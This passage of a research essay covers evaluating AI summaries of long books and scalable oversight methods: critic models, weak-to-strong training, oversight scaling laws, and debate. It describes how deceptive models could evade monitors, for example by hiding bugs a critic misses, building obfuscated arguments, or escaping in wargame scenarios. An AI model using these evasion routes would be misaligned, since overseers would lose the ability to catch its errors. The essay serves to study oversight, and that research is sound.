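In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) got readers more cheaply by recruiting 14 people who said they had already read one or more recent novels for pleasure. The researchers bought copies of 26 of those books, and five models summarized each one. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, quoting evidence from the book where they could find it.

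A reader earned $200 for checking all five summaries of a book, or $40 per summary, and the whole project cost $5,200. Although the readers had already read the books, checking took them about 11 hours per book, with the text open for reference. The method also works only for documents that people read anyway, which excludes thousands of pages of court records.

The table shows the readers' findings alongside Chang and colleagues' coherence scores for the three models that both studies tested in the same way. The two studies used different books.

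| Model | Tokens read at once | Sentences without coherence problems | Claims that readers rated faithful | Summaries that readers criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1% | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5% | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | – | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | – | 90.9% | 52.0% |

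Coherence and faithfulness rank the first three models in the same order, though with only three models there is a one in six chance of this happening by luck. The faithfulness scores are 11 to 13 points lower. This gap is approximate because the two scores count different units, sentences and claims, but using coherence to estimate accuracy would have overrated all three models. Coherence also did not predict omissions. Mixtral had the lowest coherence score, yet readers complained about omissions in its summaries no more often than in GPT-4's. The 40-book evaluation in 2021 had shown a similar pattern, in which judgments made without the book helped to rank models but not to measure their quality.

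Outright false claims ranged from 2.1% for Claude 3 Opus to 11.5% for Mixtral, and most of the other faulty claims were partly supported. Even a low error rate spoils most summaries, because each contains many claims. Claude 3 Opus averaged about 23 claims per summary. If each had an independent 90.9% chance of being faithful, the chance that all of them were would be

0.909²³ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. In fact, only five of the 130 summaries from all the models had a perfect record. These are models from early 2024, so the rates say little about current ones.

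Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the false claims. Readers could refute about 37% of them directly from the text. One summary described a brief affair between a woman named Maggie and a doctor, but the book states that the two are married. Refuting about half of the claims required indirect reasoning. One summary described a man named Dean as stirring up tension with a palace servant, but the reader explained that the scene only showed another character being protective, which a person shown that scene alone might not have known.

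Readers also found that between a third and two-thirds of the summaries, depending on the model, left out key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left an important character out of 23% of their summaries. Some models presented names from the author's biography or dedication as characters in the story.

### Whole books or merged pieces

Now that splitting a book is optional, researchers can ask whether it helps. The answer depends partly on whether the judges know the book.

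Chang and colleagues compared merging, the method Wu and colleagues' model used, with updating, in which the model goes through the book in order and revises one running summary. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, Claude 2 scored 91.1 for coherence when merging and 78.6 when updating. With pieces of 88,000 tokens, it scored 90.3 when merging and 90.9 when updating. Larger pieces did not improve merging, but they removed the disadvantage of updating, probably because the model had to revise its summary far less often.

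The proofreaders also compared GPT-4 summaries made by updating with those made by merging. They preferred the updated summaries for level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged ones in 11%, but overall they preferred the merged summaries by 54% to 44%. They had not read the books, so they could not tell whether the extra details were true or important.

Kim and colleagues' readers criticized the order of events in 33–36% of summaries from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the two models that read at least 100,000 tokens at once, compared with 46–62% for the other three. But those two models tended to overemphasize the end of a book at the expense of the beginning, which happened in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo's claims were also no more faithful than those of GPT-4, which read the books in pieces a fiftieth of the size. The models differed in other ways too, so these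 comparisons don't isolate the effect of reading more text at once.

Ou and Lapata provide the most recent direct comparison, using Llama 3.1 70B both to summarize whole books at once and to merge summaries of their parts. The model could take in 128,000 tokens, slightly less than the average novel in their collection, so the whole-book method left out the end of many books. They checked the summaries of one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*, claim by claim. In the whole-book summary, 60.0% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% in the merged summary and 72.7% in a merged summary that also drew on key sentences from the novel. Reading the whole book at once made little difference to accuracy, but this result comes from a single novel and a 2024 model.

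The hand check also supports the suspicion that automatic scores for consistency with the source favor copied wording. Of the five versions checked, the one that merged only sentences copied from the novel had the highest average score on both consistency measures, but it was the least accurate by hand, with 48.8% of its claims correct. A third measure, PRISMA, compares the facts in a summary with those in an expert-written plot summary. PRISMA ranked that version last and the most accurate version first. The comparison is loose because the scores are averages over 194 books and the hand check covers only one. Still, it suggests that automatic scoring may work better with an expert's summary of about a thousand words than with the full text.

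### How well AI judges detect false claims

An AI judge can read a whole novel for a few dollars, and it could replace human readers if its judgments matched theirs. Kim and colleagues tested this on 723 claims from seven of their books. Readers had marked 69 of the claims as false and 654 as true. The table gives F1 scores for the false claims. F1 combines the share of false claims that the judge catches with the share of claims it flags as false that really are false. A perfect score is 1.

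| Judge | What it could read | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Only the claim | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The quotations that human readers gave as evidence | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

A judge that simply called every claim false would catch all 69, but only 9.5% of its alarms would be correct, which gives

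F1 = 2 × 0.095 × 1 / (0.095 + 1) ≈ 0.17

GPT-4 Turbo without the book did no better than that. Claude 3 Opus, the best judge, also had an F1 of 0.955 on the true claims. Together, its two scores imply that it caught about 41 of the 69 false claims and wrongly rejected about 31 true ones. It therefore judged about 92% of all the claims correctly, slightly more than the 90% it would have got by calling every claim true.

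False claims are rare in good summaries, so studies of this kind have few examples to test judges on. *One Thousand and One Pairs* instead had readers write false claims themselves. For a total of $3,330, they wrote 1,001 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, about 67 recent novels they had read. Each claim cost about $1.66, almost exactly as much as in Kim and colleagues' checking, but half of the claims are false. The invented errors may differ from the ones that models make.

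#### Finding the right passage

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, show how much checking a summary depends on knowing where in the book to look. They wrote each question from a single passage of about 4,000 tokens in one of 16 recent novels. Models read the whole novel and answered with a short summary. Three graduate students agreed on whether sentences from these answers were supported by the source, and the researchers compared other judges' decisions with theirs.

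When given the whole novel, GPT-4o matched the students' verdicts on 52.9% of sentences, barely better than a coin toss. When given the right passage, it matched them on 91.6%, at about a twentieth of the cost. With the passage, the smaller GPT-4o mini matched on only 64.3%, and the majority vote of three crowd workers matched on 67.8%, so judging well takes care or skill as well as the relevant text.

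Part of GPT-4o's improvement may come from the study design. A judge with the whole novel could accept a sentence that is supported by a different chapter but not by the chosen passage.

In Kim and colleagues' test, evidence picked out by readers helped much less than the whole book. The readers' quotations averaged only 195 tokens and often made little sense out of context. Some claims also have no single passage that supports them. One reader could tell right away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Deng and colleagues avoided both problems by starting from a passage and asking about it. Someone judging an ordinary book summary gets claims without passages, and finding those passages is much of what a reader contributes.

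#### Reports and scientific papers

Automatic judges also do worse on long nonfiction than on short news. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write questions about a summary, answer them from the source, and compare those answers with the summary's. They measured how well the scores matched people's ratings of factual consistency using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With the better of their two models, the method reached 0.68 on short news articles and 0.49 on scientific papers, but at most 0.27 on government reports. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 84% of pairs the way people did for news, 74% for papers and at most 64% for reports, where guessing would give 50%.

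Nguyen and colleagues then passed the judge's criticisms back to a model so that it could revise its summaries. For patent summaries that had covered too little, the average coverage score rose from 0.43 to 0.79. But the same judge produced the criticisms and the new scores, so part of the gain may come from fitting the summaries to that judge's scoring rather than from better coverage.

For *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), people read 252 documents of about 5,000 words each before rating summaries of them. Automatic scores correlated at about 0.4 with the readers' overall ratings and about 0.6 with their ratings of whether the content came from the source.

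#### Fluent summaries

Newer models have made it riskier to judge a summary by how well it reads. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources ranged from Chinese novels to European laws. On five-point scales, people rated the human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness. But they rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Readers can judge coherence from the summary alone, but they need to know the source to judge faithfulness and informativeness.

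Readers sometimes rate a model's summaries above human-written ones for content. In a study by Costa-jussà and colleagues, they rated GPT-4o mini's short summaries about 7% higher, but the documents were far shorter than a novel.

### Summaries that cite their sources

If a summary cited the source of every claim, a person could check it without reading the whole document. In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model to do this for documents of up to 100,000 tokens. A program gives each sentence of the source a unique code, and the model writes the relevant code after each claim so that a user can look up the sentence.

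When preparing the training examples, the researchers used a program to check that every code in a summary existed in the source, and 95.2% of the examples passed. Like the quotation check in the debate experiments, this confirms that the cited sentence exists but not that it supports the claim. An AI judge scored the finished model, without human readers. It found no unsupported facts in 90.5% of the summaries, the same share as for the starting model. The large improvements were in following the format, obeying instructions and covering the main points.

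Citations should save a checker time on claims that rest on a single sentence in the book, but they don't show what a summary leaves out. Readers in Kim and colleagues' study complained of omissions in more than half of each model's summaries.

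## 2023–2026: Whether the lessons carry over to more capable AI

Raters can check a summary of a novel by reading the novel, but they may have no comparable way to check a large program, a specialist argument or a ten-year plan produced by an AI system. The summarization experiments suggested several ways to supervise such work, including giving raters critiques and splitting the work into steps they can check. Researchers have tried both on harder tasks, and some have looked for methods that work even when the supervisor remains a poor judge.

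### Critics for computer code

In 2022, AI-written critiques helped raters with a task they could already do. Code is a harder test because a rater can read every line and still miss a bug. McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT. The 2022 critic had learned only by imitating raters.

To get code with known flaws, the researchers had raters insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the raters to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The same raters then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bug themselves, they could easily tell whether a critique mentioned it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably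 because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

For comparison, people from the same pool of raters reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. For mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Those mistakes were easier for people, since a rater had already spotted each one once.

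McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The reviewers therefore had both an effort gap and a competence gap, and the effort gap seems to have mattered more.

#### Invented problems

The models also reported trivial or nonexistent problems more often than people did. In one example, ChatGPT had written a program that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked only that the path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this security hole, but also objected that the program opened files only for reading, which was at most a minor fault.

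Longer critiques catch more bugs and invent more of them. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

score = r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how strongly to favor long critiques. Suppose that a critique with three comments has a reward of 2.0 and one with five comments has a reward of 1.7. With λ at 0.1, the shorter one wins by 2.3 to 2.2. With λ at 0.2, the longer one wins by 2.7 to 2.6. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

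Some raters started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. OpenAI reports that these human-AI teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone, and that they invented fewer problems than the model alone but more than people alone.

#### Where the critics did not help

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic found a problem, a second rater looked at the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers marked as flawless. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

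In the most direct test of judgment, raters saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the critic wrote only one critique of each solution, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution. Stronger critics, or many critiques per solution, might do better. But the result shows that catching more planted bugs does not guarantee better choices between answers, which reward models learn from.

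The study also complicates the 2022 finding that models detect flaws they do not explain. The researchers trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Leike, a co-author of both studies, had expected this kind of training to reveal a model's knowledge of flaws, but here it evidently did not reveal all of it.

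### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critiques, debate and task decomposition all try to make a person a better judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such methods usually depend on some convenient feature of the task, for example that it splits into parts or that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Neither may hold if a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, so Burns and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to do a task well from a supervisor who often gets it wrong.

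The researchers reasoned that a model that can write complicated code has probably already learned a good deal about whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor only has to indicate which of the model's abilities to use, not teach them, and imperfect labels might be enough for that. The researchers regard this as a complement to better judging, since a better judge would also supply better labels.

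A small model took the part of the human supervisor in their experiments. The researchers trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

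Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on correct answers 80%, and the large model trained on the small model's labels 70%. The PGR is then (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A large model that reproduced the small model's labels exactly, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest.

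| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of questions about texts, ethics and common sense | Typically about half for GPT-4 with a supervisor at GPT-2's level | Rewarding confidence in the model's own answers (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
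| Predicting which ChatGPT answer a rater prefers | About 10% | First training on the conversations without the ratings (roughly 10–20 points more) |

The last task most resembles the summarization experiments, because it is what a reward model does, and it had the worst results. Even when the two models were fairly close in size, the stronger one almost never recovered more than 20% of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models much more capable than their raters.

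The large models partly learned to imitate their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The confidence method counters this by reinforcing the large model's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Its bounds on the large model's error identify the supervisor's quality and excessive training on the supervisor's labels as the two main limits.

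The kind of mistake a supervisor makes may matter most. Larger models agreed with a small model's errors less often than medium-sized models did, perhaps because those errors are hard to imitate. People's errors may be much easier to imitate. In 2019, OpenAI's raters preferred copied sentences, a simple preference that a model can learn from a few thousand comparisons. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, so their own results may be too optimistic in this respect.

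The second difference they name is that the large models had been pretrained on text by people who could do most of the tasks well, so the right answers were already familiar. No such text exists for abilities that no person has, so those abilities might be harder to elicit. Researchers also could not calculate the PGR for them, because the formula requires a model trained on correct answers.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

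How much weaker can an overseer be before it fails? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this by treating oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. They rated language models in each role using Elo scores, the system used for chess players. The guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

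where E_G is the guard's score at this game and E_H is the opponent's. Equal scores give 50%, and a guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Each model also had a general score from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead means people prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as possible. The line's slope can differ between guards and opponents, and this difference determines whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve.

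A weak guard need not face a strong opponent directly. It can oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, as in recursive reward modeling. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as they did for details passing up the tree of book summaries. Extra steps therefore help only in games that favor the guard. Suppose that a guard has a 300-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, that general ability counts fully toward skill in both roles, and that the final opponent is 400 points more capable:

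- In one step, the guard is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time.
- In two steps of 200 points, each guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both succeed with probability 0.64² ≈ 0.41.
- In three steps, each guard wins 72% of the time, and all three succeed with probability of about 0.38.

Two steps are best here. Without the 300-point advantage, a single step would be best, with a 9% chance of success.

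Engels and colleagues fitted the lines for four games and calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps.

| Game | What the guard must do | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading both debaters' arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
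| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. For larger gaps, the success rates fall further, and the rate for debate approaches 50%. More encouragingly, debate judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not get better at misleading them.

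The figures are rough, because they extend straight lines fitted to games between language models and assume that the steps are independent. No people acted as guards, and the opponents were instructed to deceive, which may differ from having learned to. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often mainly because their altered programs still worked, and their hidden faults were no harder to detect. The results suggest which games favor overseers, but the percentages are not forecasts.

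### When nobody can find the faulty step

Wu and colleagues split books at fixed places, and their raters could check any step against a few pages of text. Arguments aren't already laid out in passages, so someone has to decide how to divide them. Factored cognition is the hope that people who each see one small piece of a task can together do work that none of them could take in as a whole.

The research organization Ought (2020) tested it on summary-like claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. One person read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They then argued for it with subclaims and quotations, and another reader added quotations against it. The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step of the argument. A claim counted as true only if every step seemed likely to hold.

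Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The method classified 65% of 49 claims correctly when judges also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw both quotations and subclaims. But the researchers chose the most favorable rule for combining the judgments after seeing the results. Other rules gave between 55% and 67% for the larger arguments, because judges often rated the same step very differently.

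Many of the errors occurred because the relevant evidence did not fit in a quotation. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The argument for it relied on quotations in which the reviewer called the characters rich "kids" and "slumming brats", by which he meant immature adults. Other remarks in the review made their age clear, but no short quotation could show it. Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence. One argument used evidence that a reviewer was glad a banned film was reaching audiences abroad to support the claim that he was glad its political message was reaching them. The subclaims sounded relevant, and the other reader had no passage to quote to show that support was missing. Ought expected larger arguments and fuller rebuttals to help, though it had not tested this.

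#### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Debaters defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate, a problem that better quotations would not fix.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick mathematical test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, without revealing which ones. Now suppose that a dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

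1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false, but she could reliably say which one only if she could factor the number. The dishonest debater can reply that he is also sure her proof contains a mistake but cannot find it. Splitting the steps further does not help, because nearly every small step the judge inspects will be correct.

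Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain why her proof is much easier to check. The arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater would choose a plausible subclaim that was probably true if his answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong. By repeating this many times, he could collect many relevant, reasonable-sounding false claims and easily use them to defend the wrong answer.

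The reasoning that connects such claims may still go wrong at only a few steps, which makes the mistake hard to find. If one of 100 steps is faulty and the judge inspects five at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. In the other 95% of cases, she sees what she would see in an honest argument. If she rejected every long argument that depends on all its steps, she would also reject some honest ones. An expert may have reached an answer through years of experience, and an explanation a layperson can check may be far longer than the expert's own reasoning.

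Barnes and Christiano conclude that a long argument deserves trust only if someone searching it for a flaw could find one, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. They believe many important decisions meet neither condition. The errors in the book summaries were a different problem, because anyone who read the right pages could find a mistake such as a leaf summary naming the wrong murderer.

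*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. A second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability without having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that neither system can find it, the estimator can give many of the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

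Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover, but the method also rejects some true claims. An honest prover is sure to win only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that needs 100 independent steps is not stable. If each step has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, compared with 0.90 if each step has a probability of 99.9%. The case for a program backed by many overlapping tests is more stable, because it survives doubts about any one test.

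An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and fixed the error. The theorem also describes idealized debaters, so it is still unclear how many real questions have stable arguments.

### Practice on models that are not trying to deceive

In most of these experiments, the supervised model had no reason to hide anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection on this point when they commented on a draft of Cotra's 2021 proposal to practice on existing models.

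Yudkowsky accepted that sandwiching could test an important question, whether a method that protects easily fooled people still works when people who are harder to fool check the results. But he thought the test depended on conditions that a much more capable system would break. The model must be unable to predict people's psychology in detail and unaware that better judges will check its answers later. Training must apply only moderate pressure, and the model must not change the world in which people then use it. He wanted researchers to list such conditions openly. He also objected to treating a model as a "solid black box" and shaping it only from outside, and hoped for methods that would show what it was thinking.

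Hubinger shared this preference. He thought that if a model is already trying to trick the tools that inspect its thinking, "we've already lost", so the tools are most useful during training, to keep such a model from developing. He also worried that people who set out to make a model good at medical advice would spend most of their time on medicine and learn little about honesty.

Cotra replied that her proposal had room for both kinds of work, and she added a note about studying models' internal reasoning. But she was wary of selecting models because they looked good to existing inspection tools, since that could teach a model to fool the tools. She thought a project devoted to honesty would drift toward correcting lies that people can easily spot, whereas hard practical tasks force researchers to deal with models that know more than their judges. Hubinger said this made him more convinced.

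They disagreed less about the summarization work itself. Yudkowsky said that it had at least produced a more efficient way to apply pressure from outside, and both men wanted to see more research like the Reddit experiment. Leike has continued in the direction Cotra proposed. He co-authored McAleese and colleagues' study and Burns and colleagues' paper, which argues that researchers can already use experiments to make progress on supervising superhuman models.

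Much of the disagreement is about what evidence is sufficient. Cotra thought a method could turn out to be good enough for the models people actually build, even without an argument in advance that it must be safe. But good behavior in a test is poor evidence if the model is deceptive. If an honest model and a deceptive one would both write accurate summaries 95% of the time when they expect someone to check, an accurate summary doesn't help show which one wrote it.

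Planted flaws partly avoid this problem because they test the checker, not the model's motives. If a critic catches 80% of planted bugs, that result doesn't depend on who planted them. But a model deliberately hiding a bug would try to choose one of the 20% that the critic misses, so the critic's catch rate against that model could be far lower.

### Supervising AI's work in late 2026

AI critics have since moved from experiments into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every code change proposed by OpenAI's engineers. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only short pieces of code, this reviewer can search the whole project and run programs. With that access, it caught more serious problems and raised fewer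 false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues found that engineers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time, so they designed it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

benefit = P(correct) × savings − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that has a 50% chance of being right and would save an hour saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. A comment about a typo that has a 90% chance of being right and would save 2 minutes saves 1.8 − 5 − 1 = −4.2 minutes on average, so the reviewer should leave it out. Under this policy, the reviewer misses somewhat more real bugs. For checks during training, where no engineer has to read the comments, OpenAI accepts more false alarms to catch more errors.

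The AI reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to avoid its own checks. The team can't measure this directly, so it tracks whether the reviewer remains about as useful on the model's code as on people's. So far it has, but when the researchers gave the reviewer less computing power, its performance dropped faster on the model's code.

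One of their tests has the same weakness as ratings by people who have not read the book. It measures how many problems the reviewer finds from a list of those somebody had already noticed. The team also warns that engineers may come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. It regards code review as only one of several protections, alongside monitoring a model's actions and written reasoning.

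How much this matters depends on the kind of work. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a simple program then checks every step, so a dishonest prover cannot hide a false step even in a long proof. AI systems settled several long-open problems in this way in 2026. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but the statement is usually short.

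Code falls somewhere in between. Tests are mechanical, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include, and the bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study remained in code that looked finished.

Reports and plans have no such checker. Suppose an AI agent spends a week reading a company's records and writes a 20-page report on whether to buy the company. The manager who receives the report is in much the same position as a rater with a summary of a novel she has not read. She can see whether the report is coherent and look up the records it cites, but if the agent left out a contract that would ruin the deal, the citations will not lead her to it. She could, in principle, read all the records herself. She could not check a ten-year plan this way, because much of what would show whether it is good has not happened yet.
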